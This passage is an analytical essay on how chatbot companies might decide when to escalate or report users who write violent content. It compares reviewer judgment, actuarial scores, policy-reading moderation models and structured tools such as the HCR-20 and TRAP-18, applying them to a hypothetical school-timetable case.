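In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (1973), Meehl mentions his own patients and says that psychoanalytic practice and statistical prediction can be reconciled. But he thought clinicians far too often claimed to have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding a statistical prediction. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and the injury almost rules out a predicted trip. The exceptions that clinicians claim are more often interpretations, such as a sense that a patient is angrier than he appears, and nobody has checked how well they predict the outcome.

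If decisive facts were common and people were good at recognising them, extra information should give people a clear advantage over a formula. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin in which counsellors and an equation both predicted the grades of new college students. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further tests and an eight-page form about the student's life, and they interviewed each student. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

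An example with invented figures shows why false exceptions matter. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain a decisive fact that makes the formula wrong, and that the formula is right in 90% of the other 990. Staff recognise all ten, but they also think they see a decisive fact in 50 ordinary cases. The formula was probably right in 45 of those and wrong in 5. By overriding it in all 60 cases, staff correct 15 errors and create 45 new ones.

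This calculation weights all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. If an override only sends a case to an investigator, 45 mistaken overrides may be acceptable in exchange for correcting 15 of the formula's errors. If it sends police officers to someone's home, 45 mistakes do much more harm. The broken-leg argument is therefore stronger for overrides that lead to a closer look than for those that lead to a referral.

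### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment is often flawed, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked. When they wrote together, they were surprised to agree on most points. In their view, people develop skilled intuition only where observable cues have a stable relationship with what happens next, and where they can practise for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

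Kahneman and Klein report that the fire commanders Klein studied rarely compared options. A commander usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if something seemed likely to go wrong. There are often warning signs before a burning building collapses, and commanders quickly learn whether they read them correctly.

Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was confident he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt he understood each candidate. So colleagues shouldn't give much weight to a reviewer's certainty about a user.

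Escalation work may offer some valid cues. Users who name a victim, a method and a date are probably more dangerous than those who don't. But Kahneman and Klein treat even loan default as hard to predict because so few borrowers default, and attacks by flagged users must be far rarer. Reviewers also have only text to work from, and can't observe a person's voice, face or surroundings as a police officer or psychiatrist could.

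Lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Reviewers hardly ever learn what became of a user they dismissed, and the police may not reply to a referral. In the case of the Florida analyst who threatened his former girlfriend, officers arrested him about six days after the FBI passed the chats to the sheriff's office, according to Huxiu. He had kept contacting her from temporary numbers after she tried to block him. A reviewer who heard this would learn that the threats matched his behaviour, but still wouldn't know whether he would have killed her.

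Reviewers may also learn the wrong lessons from what feedback they get. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings where this happens. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid, but who was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between. Similarly, a reviewer might take a criminal charge as proof that a user was dangerous, when prosecutors were relying on the same words as the reviewer. Dismissals will also nearly always seem correct because hardly any users carry out an attack, so a reviewer who dismissed every case unread could go years without hearing of a mistake.

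Defenders of deliberation might reply that companies can improve these conditions. They can train reviewers on past cases, ask the police what they found, and hire investigators who have assessed threats elsewhere. OpenAI already consults experts in difficult cases. The research on neonatal nurses offers some support for this reply, because the researchers turned the signs they had identified into a training programme for new nurses.

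The reply is only partly convincing. Reviewers who study past attackers' messages will learn what attackers wrote, but not how many harmless people wrote the same things, so their training would also need plenty of harmless cases. Specialists may have learned their skills from interviews and home visits that a chatbot company can't conduct. Grove and Meehl also found, across the studies they reviewed, that experience made little or no difference to how well clinicians predicted compared with a formula.

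Kahneman and Klein's idea of "fractionated expertise" supports a more modest defence. Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Experienced reviewers may well become good at telling fiction from a confession, or at noticing when a user is testing the safeguards. Those skills deserve some trust, but they don't make reviewers good at predicting violence.

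### Reviewers discuss the school timetable

Suppose three reviewers meet to discuss the school timetable case. Ruth used to be a police investigator, Daniel has reviewed role-play for two years, and Mei is a psychologist. They quickly agree that violent fiction alone is a weak warning sign. The user's clean record doesn't reassure them much, since someone planning a first attack could also have one.

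They then look for details that a short summary could leave out. They check whether the story has a plot and other characters or keeps returning to doors and corridors. They also check whether the user mentioned the novel unprompted or only after the chatbot refused something, and exactly what the user asked about the school day. Suppose the characters are well developed, the user mentioned the novel unprompted, and the user asked when lunch starts.

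Daniel thinks the user is a writer borrowing details from a familiar place. Ruth points out that a novelist can invent a lunch hour, and that this user wrote about an unnamed school for three days. Both positions are reasonable. Ruth believes that people planning attacks ask such questions far more often than writers do, while Daniel believes the difference is small. Neither has figures, and they can't get them by talking. They also disagree about which mistake would be worse, because Ruth has seen police ignore warnings and Daniel has seen how often violent role-play leads to no real violence.

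A single fact could settle the argument. If the user had uploaded twelve chapters in January that were set at that school, Ruth would probably agree not to refer the case. If the user had sent a message about buying a rifle, Daniel would probably agree to refer it. A fixed rule to refer anyone who asks about a real school after violent role-play would require a referral in both cases.

Mei proposes a premortem, Klein's method in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. The reviewers do it twice. They first imagine that they dismissed the case and the user attacked the school, and they write that nobody checked whether the user had any connection to the school. They then imagine that they referred the case and police searched the home of a harmless novelist, and they write that nobody read the story to the end. They agree to give the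 case to an investigator and leave the account open overnight.

If the investigator finds nothing new, Ruth and Daniel will have the same disagreement on Friday, with no agreed way to resolve it. The decision could then depend on which of them is more senior or who is working that day.

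## The case for fixed rules and statistical scores

Ruth and Daniel had the same facts about the school timetable case and still disagreed about whether to refer the user. Supporters of fixed rules think the company should have decided in advance what to do when someone asks about a real school after days of violent role-play, so that the outcome would not depend on who reviewed the case.

A rule can be consistently wrong, but consistent mistakes are easier to find and correct. Suppose a company refers everyone who scores five or more on a checklist to the police. It can apply a cut-off of four to last year's files and count how many more people it would have reported. If staff had decided those cases in meetings, the company couldn't rerun the decisions under a different standard. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account. Anyone with the file could check that claim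 against a written rule, but under flexible criteria outsiders have to trust the company.

Fatigue matters less under a rule, since a reviewer at the end of a night shift can still add up eight points. Pressure from above may too. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that executives overruled investigators, which OpenAI denies. If a rule had required a referral, an executive who wanted to stop it would have had to override the rule on the record or change it for everybody. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) gives a milder example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In 1970 he suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to divide fellowship cuts among departments. He was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realising that it could not make the cuts by intuition.

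But executives can also write the rules. OpenAI says it did not refer the account because the case fell short of its threshold, and a company that wants to avoid publicity could set its threshold high. People may also reject a good formula because its errors are easy to see. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although clinicians also make errors and few keep count of them.

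### How to build a score

A company building an actuarial instrument first chooses items, which are facts about a case that should make harm more likely. Two reviewers should be able to score an item the same way, so "asks when people will be at a real place" is a better item than "seems fixated". The company then gives each item a weight, adds up the points and sets cut-offs, the totals at which it takes some action. Finally, it tests the instrument on cases that were not used to build it.

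The test on fresh cases matters because weights fitted to one group of cases partly reflect chance patterns in that group. Dawes discusses an attempt to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures. With the best-fitting weights, the predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation fell to 0.57 for students left out of the fitting.

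Here is an invented list for threats of violence, with one point per item, applied to the school timetable case. It illustrates the method and is not fit for real use.

| Invented item | Points |
|---|---|
| Describes or threatens an attack on people, in fiction or otherwise | 1 |
| Returns to the subject on three or more days | 1 |
| Then asks about a real place of the same kind | 1 |
| Asks when people will be there | 1 |
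| Names a particular person as the target | 0 |
| Mentions having or wanting a weapon | 0 |
| Gives a date or deadline | 0 |
| States an intention to do harm outside any story | 0 |
| Total | 4 of 8 |

Suppose the company dismisses cases with totals of 0 to 2, sends those with 3 to 5 to an investigator, and sends those with 6 or more to senior staff, who consider a referral. The user's case would go to an investigator, which is also what Ruth, Daniel and Mei decided after a meeting and two premortems.

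One flaw in the list is that the timetable question earned points under two items, although merging them would leave a total of 3 and the same result. A worse problem is that the man in San Francisco who threatened Anthropic's chief executive would also score 4, for the threat, the named person, the weapon and the stated intention, so no cut-off could separate him from someone who may be a novelist. The company could give more weight to weapons and named targets, or add a fixed rule that sends any case with both straight to senior staff. Either change seems sensible, but a company that keeps adjusting its list to fit famous cases may end up with a list that works only on those cases.

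### Why crude weights often work

Statisticians normally estimate weights from outcomes, but a chatbot company knows of very few attacks. Dawes's "improper" linear models are the best answer to this problem. A linear model multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes calls it "proper" if statisticians chose the weights to give the best predictions, and "improper" if the weights came from anywhere else, such as a hunch. In one example, which Harford (2026) retells in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, the model is a couple's rate of sex minus their rate of arguments. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

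Dawes and his co-author Corrigan also tried weights of random size. They put the items on a common scale and fixed only the direction of each, so that a better test score never counted against a student. They built 10,000 such models for each set of data and compared them with equal weights and with fitted ones. These are three of their results, given as correlations with the outcome:

| Outcome | Cases and items | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on fresh cases |
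|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 items | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 items | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students, 3 items | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than fitted ones for both groups of students and clearly worse for the patients. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per item before they beat equal weights. The patient study had 78 patients per item, while the study of grades had only nine students per item. By that standard, the invented eight-item list would need 120 to 160 cases with known outcomes, and even that would be far too few for a rare harm.

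The exact weights matter so little because much of a score's power comes from adding several weak signs together. Suppose there are M items, each with a correlation of r with the outcome and c with every other item. The correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is then:

Mr / √(M + M(M − 1)c)

If five items each correlate 0.2 with the outcome (r) and 0.1 with each other (c), their sum correlates 1/√7, or about 0.38, with the outcome, nearly twice as much as any single item. If the items overlap heavily, with c = 0.6, the sum reaches only 0.24. A company therefore gains more from finding items that measure different things than from fine-tuning the weights. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Kahneman's recipe, which is to choose predictors with some validity, make them comparable and weight them equally.

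A company could also fit weights to its reviewers' many past decisions, a method Dawes calls bootstrapping. The resulting formula tends to be more accurate than the people whose decisions it is based on, because it removes their day-to-day variation. But random weights did about as well, so the judges' sense of which items mattered most added little.

Experts are still needed. In Dawes's view, they are good at choosing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining the information. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

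These results depend on each item pointing in the same direction whatever the values of the others, and violence cases may not meet that condition. A question about school hours is much more worrying after three days of violent role-play than it is from a parent. A list can handle this only if somebody makes the combination an item, as in the third line of the invented list. For some items, such as a user's claim to be writing a novel, nobody knows whether they raise or lower the risk. Dawes's outcomes, such as grades and diagnoses, were also common and easy to record, so the results may not apply to shootings.

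Equal weights can sometimes also settle a dispute about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and opponents said it would cause far worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what goals a bullet should meet and had ballistics experts rate bullets on each goal. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each goal should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

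Ruth and Daniel were arguing about facts and values at once. A company that uses a score can settle the values once, when it sets the cut-off, and leave reviewers to establish the facts. Setting the cut-off still involves a trade-off, which Denver was lucky to avoid by finding a bullet that was better on both counts. A lower cut-off on the same score may catch more attackers, but only by also sending the police to more harmless people.

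### Where the law already sets a rule

Companies already follow a fixed rule for child sexual abuse material, where there are too many cases to discuss each one in a meeting. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company that obtains actual knowledge of an apparent offence "shall" report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, a plain summary of the current law, explains that a company "may" also report signs that such a crime is planned or imminent. So even for the same crimes, Congress required companies to report apparent offences but let them decide whether to report what might happen next. Most decisions about violent users also concern what might happen next, and this law covers only the sexual exploitation of children.

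OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. In a letter to US senators, it said it had made 947 in the first half of 2024. Reports therefore rose about 134-fold, but the pieces of content in them rose only 39-fold, from 3,252 to 126,226, so the company probably changed how it groups material into reports.

Fiction causes less trouble in child sexual exploitation cases than in violence cases, because reviewers don't have to work out whether the user is really a novelist. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company bans users who try to get its models to write stories that sexualise children, and reports them when apparent abuse material is involved.

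Reviewers still have to judge new images, which aren't in any database of known files. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for these images, built with NCMEC's help. It gives each image a score to guide human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. That would nearly double the share of flags that are correct, since 1 / 0.52 is about 1.9.

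Many flags are still wrong. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from two companies that tested the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and at invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Automatic reporting at fal would have wrongly accused people in up to 28% of those high-confidence cases. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says OpenAI approves outside organisations to use the classifier only if they have a way to review what it flags and report it to NCMEC.

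OpenAI also published detailed error rates, which illustrate supporters' point that people can count the errors scores make. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a serious concern but credit OpenAI with making it visible. They add that such figures help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review. A team of reviewers might have an equally wide gap, but nobody would know without a similar test.

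An equivalent for violence would be much harder to build. OpenAI could train and test the image classifier on material from past cases because an expert can identify what an image shows, but nobody can tell in the same way from a conversation whether its author will attack someone.

### Models that apply a written policy

A language model can now read a company's written policy and a conversation, and decide whether the conversation breaks the policy. Rules used to work best on things a simple program could detect, such as a keyword or a matching file, but a model can apply a rule like "escalate if the user describes an attack on a school and later asks about a real one", even if the user never types the word "attack".

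OpenAI uses an internal model of this kind, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, so it often starts with a strict policy for a new product and adjusts it later. The checking takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some launches. The approach was still in use in April 2026, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* described a monitor that checks both the request and the finished image.

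In October 2025, OpenAI tested a version that outside developers can run. The tests used F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of violations that are caught. Both sizes of the model scored 82.9% on a set of moderation examples from 2022, according to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. On ToxicChat, another test set, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%. If the two shares were equal, a score of 83% would mean that the model missed 17 of every 100 violations and that 17 of every 100 flags were wrong. That error rate would be tolerable for choosing which cases a person reviews next, but much too high for deciding when to call the police.

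GPT-5, a much more capable model at the time, scored 79.8%, and its reasoning version scored 81.0%. Because greater general ability improved the score so little, some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous policies or disputed labels. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could do better than a model reasoning from the policy. Models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones probably score higher.

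Consistency needs a separate test, because F1 does not show whether a model gives the same answer twice. A language model may change its answer when someone reruns a case or rewords one sentence. A company can easily measure this by running each file several times and counting the disagreements, which would be difficult with staff, who get tired and remember the file. It could also ask the model only whether each item on a list is present, and use a fixed formula to add up the score. Staff could then check each answer against the messages. But all these tests measure whether text breaks a policy. Even if a model applied the policy perfectly, its ability to find dangerous people would depend on how well the policy identifies them.

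### Missing outcomes, stale items and known criteria

The lack of outcome data is the most serious objection to scores. Dawes shows how to build a score without fitted weights, but a company using equal weights still doesn't know what total justifies calling the police. Remus and Jenicke objected that correlations don't reflect how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best from a group, as when a university fills a fixed number of places, and that this requires only a good ranking.

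His reply works for an investigator's queue, because investigators who can handle 40 cases a day can take the 40 with the highest scores. It doesn't work for referrals, because there is no quota of users to report, and on a quiet day the right number may be zero.

A company could partly fill the gap by recording outcomes that are more common than attacks and arrive sooner, such as whether an investigator found that a user had lied about writing a novel or had a history with the person threatened. It would also need to investigate some low-scoring cases at random, because otherwise it would only learn about users with high scores. The results would show how well the score identifies worrying cases, which is useful but not the same as identifying future attackers.

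Items and scores also go out of date. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free tool for scoring text and images, warns developers that policies based on its scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the underlying model. A cut-off of 0.8 might pick out different users in June than it did in March, even if nobody has changed the rule. Misuse changes as well. In a foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), the heads of a state attorneys general's task force write that "static solutions are insufficient". A company can deal with some of this by retesting on a schedule, but it can only test against misuse it already knows about.

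Some users will adapt if they know the criteria. They can change their wording more easily than what they need to find out, so criteria based on the latter should work for longer. A company can also keep its criteria private and publish only its error rates. That makes evasion harder, but a user who loses an account then has no way to argue that the company scored the case wrongly. Staff deliberation is somewhat less vulnerable to evasion, although users can also learn what reassures staff.

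Scores can also look more exact than they are. A total of 4 out of 8 does not mean a 50% chance of violence, and a model's output of 0.83 can't be read as an 83% chance unless someone has checked the model's scores against actual outcomes. Even the formulas Dawes recommends leave most of the variation in outcomes unexplained. When a dean complained that a formula's correlation with later ratings of graduate students was only 0.4, Dawes answered that this accounted for 16% of the variation and asked why anyone assumed the other 84% was predictable. A company could avoid some false precision by giving reviewers a category instead of a decimal, with the number of past cases in that category and what investigators found in them.

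## The case for structured professional judgment

A score of 4 out of 8 sends the school timetable case to an investigator but doesn't help the investigator decide what to do next. Supporters of structured professional judgment see this as the main weakness of scores. Under their method, assessors still work through a set list of factors, but they also explain how this particular person might come to harm someone, plan how to prevent it, and choose the final rating themselves.

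Structured professional judgment grew out of violence risk assessment in psychiatric services in the 1990s. Research had already shown that formulas predicted violence better than clinicians working without any structure. But the formulas relied largely on facts that treatment couldn't change, such as a patient's age at the first offence. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) describes a new generation of tools that psychologists developed from the mid-1990s to prevent violence as well as assess it.

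Hart and Logan (2011) argue for these tools in *Formulation of Violence Risk Using Evidence-Based Assessments*. Suppose a formula gives a patient a 10% chance of violence. That could mean a 10% chance that he will kill his family with an axe next week because of a delusion, or a 10% chance that he will commit a minor act of violence in the next ten years. A hospital would need to respond very differently to each, but staff can't tell from the figure which they are facing. A formula for severe violence within a week could address this, but the hospital, like the chatbot company, would have too few cases to learn from.

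### The seven steps of the HCR-20

The HCR-20, which Hart helped write, is the most researched of these tools. Its name stands for its 20 historical, clinical and risk management factors. The first version appeared in 1993 and the current one, Version 3, in 2013.

Assessors first gather information from interviews, records and people who know the person, then rate whether each factor is present. *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) is a one-page form with the options no, partly and yes, and assessors can omit a factor if they lack reliable information. The historical factors include past violence and substance use. The clinical factors cover recent problems, such as violent thoughts, and the risk management factors cover problems the person is likely to face soon, such as an unstable home.

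In the third step, assessors rate how relevant each factor is to this person's risk. Palo Alto University's *General Violence Risk* counts a factor as relevant if it contributed to past violence, could influence a decision to act violently, makes it harder to solve problems peacefully, or needs attention to reduce the risk. If an unemployed man has only ever been violent when drunk, for instance, his drinking probably matters much more than his unemployment.

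Assessors next write a formulation, an explanation of how the relevant factors could lead to violence. Hart and Logan treat violence as a choice, even when the person makes it quickly and badly. Factors they call motivators, such as a wish for revenge, increase the reward a person expects from violence. Disinhibitors make the expected consequences less of a deterrent, as when someone no longer minds going to prison. Destabilisers, such as psychosis, disturb the person's control over decisions.

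The fifth step is to imagine what the person might do. Assessors consider a repeat of earlier violence, something less serious, something worse, and a change in the pattern, such as a new kind of victim. They drop the implausible scenarios and plan for the rest, using monitoring, treatment, supervision and safety measures for possible victims.

Finally, assessors give separate ratings of low, moderate or high for future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence, and set a date to review the case. They use no formula. The manual for the previous version advised clinicians against adding up the factors and sorting people by fixed cut-offs.

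Separate ratings could be useful to a chatbot company. A user who writes about a massacre but gives no date would not meet the single test of "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI applied in the Tumbler Ridge case. With the HCR-20's ratings, staff could rate imminence as low and still treat the possible harm as grave.

Researchers have tested very little of this procedure. Challinor and colleagues found 191 studies that used the previous version, and 176 of them added up the item scores, against the manual's advice. None of 21 studies of Version 3 examined the scenarios or the management plans. Only one study in the whole literature tested whether using the HCR-20 changed how much violence occurred. Most of the evidence for the tool therefore shows that its list works as a score, which supporters of formulas could accept.

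### Making a threat and posing one

Someone planning to kill a public figure may have no psychiatric history and no criminal record. The US Secret Service developed a different approach, called threat assessment, for such people. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Many people who make threats never intend to act, and some dangerous people never make a threat.

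*Threat Assessment* (Borum, Fein and colleagues, 1999) reports that none of the 43 people who had attacked a US public figure in the previous 50 years had sent a threat directly to the target. But attackers often tell friends, relatives or colleagues about their plans, and some write about them in diaries. Threat assessors use the term "leakage" for an attacker's disclosure of intent to others.

A chat log could contain leakage that the target and the police would never see. The woman in Bonita Springs told deputies that she used Claude as a diary. But most research on leakage starts with known attackers, so it leaves out harmless people who wrote similar things. The Secret Service has investigated thousands of threats against the people it protects, and very few of those who made the threats attempted an attack.

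In a threat assessment, investigators work through ten guiding questions, including what the person has told others, whether they have shown an interest in weapons or past attacks, whether they could carry out a plan, and whether they have suffered a recent loss. They check the person's account against other sources and ask whether people close to the person are worried. They then try to manage the threat, perhaps through prosecution, mental health care, or help with the problem behind the grievance.

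Reddy, Borum and colleagues (2001) point out in *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* that success in preventing violence depends on finding a response that helps, rather than on correctly predicting who will attack. A school can find a troubled student a mentor without knowing whether the student would ever have hurt anyone. Allely and Wicks (2022) likewise think that targeted attacks are probably too rare to predict accurately but can still be prevented.

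The argument works well when the response is to assign a mentor, but much less well when it is to send armed police. A company can justify a mild response on weak evidence, but before it refers a user to the police it still needs to estimate how likely the user is to attack. Fein and colleagues also warn that an interview can make matters worse, for example if a suicidal stalker concludes that time is running out. A police visit could have the same effect.

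Reddy and colleagues did not think guided professional judgment, their name for structured professional judgment, suited planned school attacks. In 2001 there was little research on the risk factors for such attacks, and findings about patients and convicted offenders might not apply to students, so they wanted investigators to reason from the facts of the case. In practice, investigators who ask ten set questions and then decide for themselves seem to be using much the same method. But the criticism about evidence is a good one, and it also applies to chatbot users, for whom nobody has a tested list of risk factors.

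### Warning behaviours of lone attackers

The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy built the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, a structured tool for assessing the threat of lone attackers. In Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, he says he had watched counterterrorism staff struggle to decide which cases were most urgent and most serious.

Eight of the 18 indicators are warning behaviours, which suggest that an attack may be getting closer. "Pathway" means researching, planning or preparing an attack. "Fixation" is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, and "identification" means seeing oneself as a warrior or a successor to earlier attackers. "Last resort" is a belief that violence is now necessary and cannot wait. The others are leakage, a direct threat, a first act of violence unrelated to the planned attack, and a burst of activity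 related to the target.

The other ten indicators are longer-term characteristics, including a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, a failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, and mental disorder. Many harmless people have several of these, so they are better reasons to watch a case than to call the police.

*Preventing single actor extremist attacks* (Collins and Goodwill, 2020) describes how assessors mark each indicator as present, absent or unknown. The "unknown" option matters for chat logs, because a user who never mentions a gun may still have one.

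In *TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos*, Kupper and Meloy also applied the tool to text alone, using the manifestos of 30 lone offenders who had planned or committed attacks. This is encouraging for anyone who has only messages to work from. But people write manifestos to explain an attack, and most chatbot users have no such purpose. The study also has the same gap as the research on leakage, because it included only offenders.

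Some attackers also stop writing before they attack. *Going Dark* (2025) describes a man who went silent online in January 2016 and prepared his attack for two and a half years, while his targets assumed he had moved on. A company shouldn't assume a user has become safe because the violent messages have stopped.

### Transient and substantive threats in schools

US public schools recorded more than 480,000 student threats of physical attack in the 2007–2008 school year, about 20,000 of them involving a weapon. Many schools followed a fixed rule, known as zero tolerance, and removed any student who made a threat, whether it was a joke or a murder plan. In 2001 the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed an alternative, now called the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines.

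In *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*, Cornell and Lovegrove (2012) describe threat assessment by a team that usually includes a school administrator, a police officer assigned to the school and at least one mental health professional. The team follows a seven-step decision tree to work out what a student meant by a threat. If the threat is transient, meaning it poses no serious danger, an administrator can often resolve it alone. If it is substantive, the team investigates further and, in the most serious cases, consults the police officer. The team also tries to solve the problem behind the threat, such as a conflict with another student.

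Cornell, Allen and Fan published a randomised trial of the guidelines in 2012. They randomly chose 20 of a school district's 40 schools to receive training, while the other 20 waited a year. Over the school year, 100 students in the trained schools and 101 in the others made threats that came to the staff's attention.

| What happened to the student | Trained schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
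| Received counselling | 56% | 25% |
| School held a meeting with the parents | 75% | 55% |
| Suspended for more than ten days | 25% | 49% |
| Moved to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

Cornell and Lovegrove write that students in the trained schools were about one-third as likely to receive a long suspension, but that figure compares odds, adjusted for factors such as the severity of the threat. In plain percentages, the risk roughly halved, which is still a large effect. The effects did not differ significantly between Black and White students, although the trial included only 48 White students and could easily have missed a difference.

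The trial measured how schools responded to threats, not how many attacks they prevented. Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, too few to compare the groups. Cornell also helped design the guidelines he was testing. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020), a later evaluation, discloses this conflict of interest. About half the students in the untrained schools avoided a long suspension, so those schools can't have been applying zero tolerance very strictly.

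The trial gives a chatbot company fairly good evidence that a structured procedure can make staff respond less harshly to threats, but no evidence that the procedure catches more attackers. School staff can also meet the student and the parents and offer counselling, while a company reviewer has only an account and a few days of messages.

### The same method in a boardroom

As an army psychologist, Kahneman had made confident assessments of officer candidates that proved almost worthless. In 1956 he changed how the Israeli army interviewed recruits. Instead of giving each recruit one overall rating, interviewers scored six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A plain average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

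*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) applied the same idea to business under the name "mediating assessments protocol". Suppose a board is deciding whether to buy a competitor. Its advisers list the key questions in advance, such as likely savings and hidden debts, and rate the evidence on each question separately. Board members review the ratings one at a time and keep their overall opinions to themselves until they have seen every rating. Then they discuss the purchase and vote.

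The protocol has no fixed weights because executives dislike them and the factors may interact. But the board considers any make-or-break question first and can stop if it finds, for example, accounting fraud. According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman told an interviewer that one of the protocol's main purposes was "basically to delay intuition". People form impressions quickly and then interpret ambiguous facts to fit them. A reviewer who has just read three days of violent role-play may well find a question about lunchtime sinister before considering any other explanation.

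Kahneman and colleagues also suggest rating each case against known examples instead of on an abstract scale. A chatbot company has plenty of past cases to use as examples. Reviewers could ask whether a user's interest in a real place is more specific than in a case they all remember, which is easier than deciding whether it is "moderate".

Most of the evidence for the protocol comes from research on job interviews. At a venture capital firm that adopted it, members believed it saved time and improved several decisions, but any measurable effect on results would take years to appear.

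### The school timetable case, step by step

Suppose Mei, the psychologist among the three reviewers, applies the HCR-20 to the school timetable case. She tries to rate the 20 factors using only the messages and the account's history, because she can't interview the user, call a relative or see any medical or police records.

| Group | What Mei can rate from the chat log | What the chat log does not show |
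|---|---|---|
| Historical | Violent attitudes, at most tentatively | Past violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, traumatic experiences, response to treatment or supervision |
| Clinical | Violent ideation or intent, partly present | Insight, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, response to treatment or supervision |
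| Risk management | None | Professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, stress or coping |

Mei has to omit at least 18 of the 20 factors, so the HCR-20 is a poor tool for this user, though she can see from the gaps that a clean account doesn't rule out a criminal record. Other users tell chatbots a lot about their drinking, jobs and break-ups. Mei could rate more factors for them, but she would usually have to rely on what they said.

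TRAP-18 fits the case somewhat better because it has more items about planning. But the timetable question counts as "pathway" behaviour only if the user is planning an attack, and the role-play counts as leakage only if the user means it, so Mei marks both as unknown. The HCR-20 form has a line for other considerations, where she records the user's move from an unnamed school to a real one and rates it as highly relevant.

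For the formulation, Mei writes two explanations. The user may be a novelist, or may be rehearsing an attack and using the novel as cover. A novelist would probably have drafts and would ask about many features of the setting. Someone planning an attack would be more likely to ask about entrances, guards or how quickly the police arrive. Mei uses these differences to decide what the investigator should look for.

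She knows of no earlier violence that the user might repeat. In her mildest scenario, the user sends the school a frightening message, and in her worst, the user attacks the school within days. She adds a twist in which the user is mainly suicidal, or is angry with one teacher and has no interest in anyone else at the school.

The company can do only part of what a hospital could. It can monitor the account, have the chatbot suggest a crisis line, or restrict what the user can do. It can't provide treatment, and to protect the school it would have to contact the school or the police. Mei recommends leaving the account open, with a person reading new messages as they arrive. If the user asks how to get past a locked door or mentions getting a gun, staff will refer the case at once. If the investigator finds a long draft of a story set at that school, staff will close the case.

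She rates the risk of future violence as moderate, the risk of serious physical harm as high because the feared act is a shooting, and the risk of imminent violence as low because the user has mentioned no date or weapon. She sets the next review for the following morning. The case again goes to investigation, as it did after the reviewers' discussion and under the invented score. But Ruth and Daniel now know which new facts would change the decision, so seniority need not settle their disagreement on Friday.

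### Bias in the final rating

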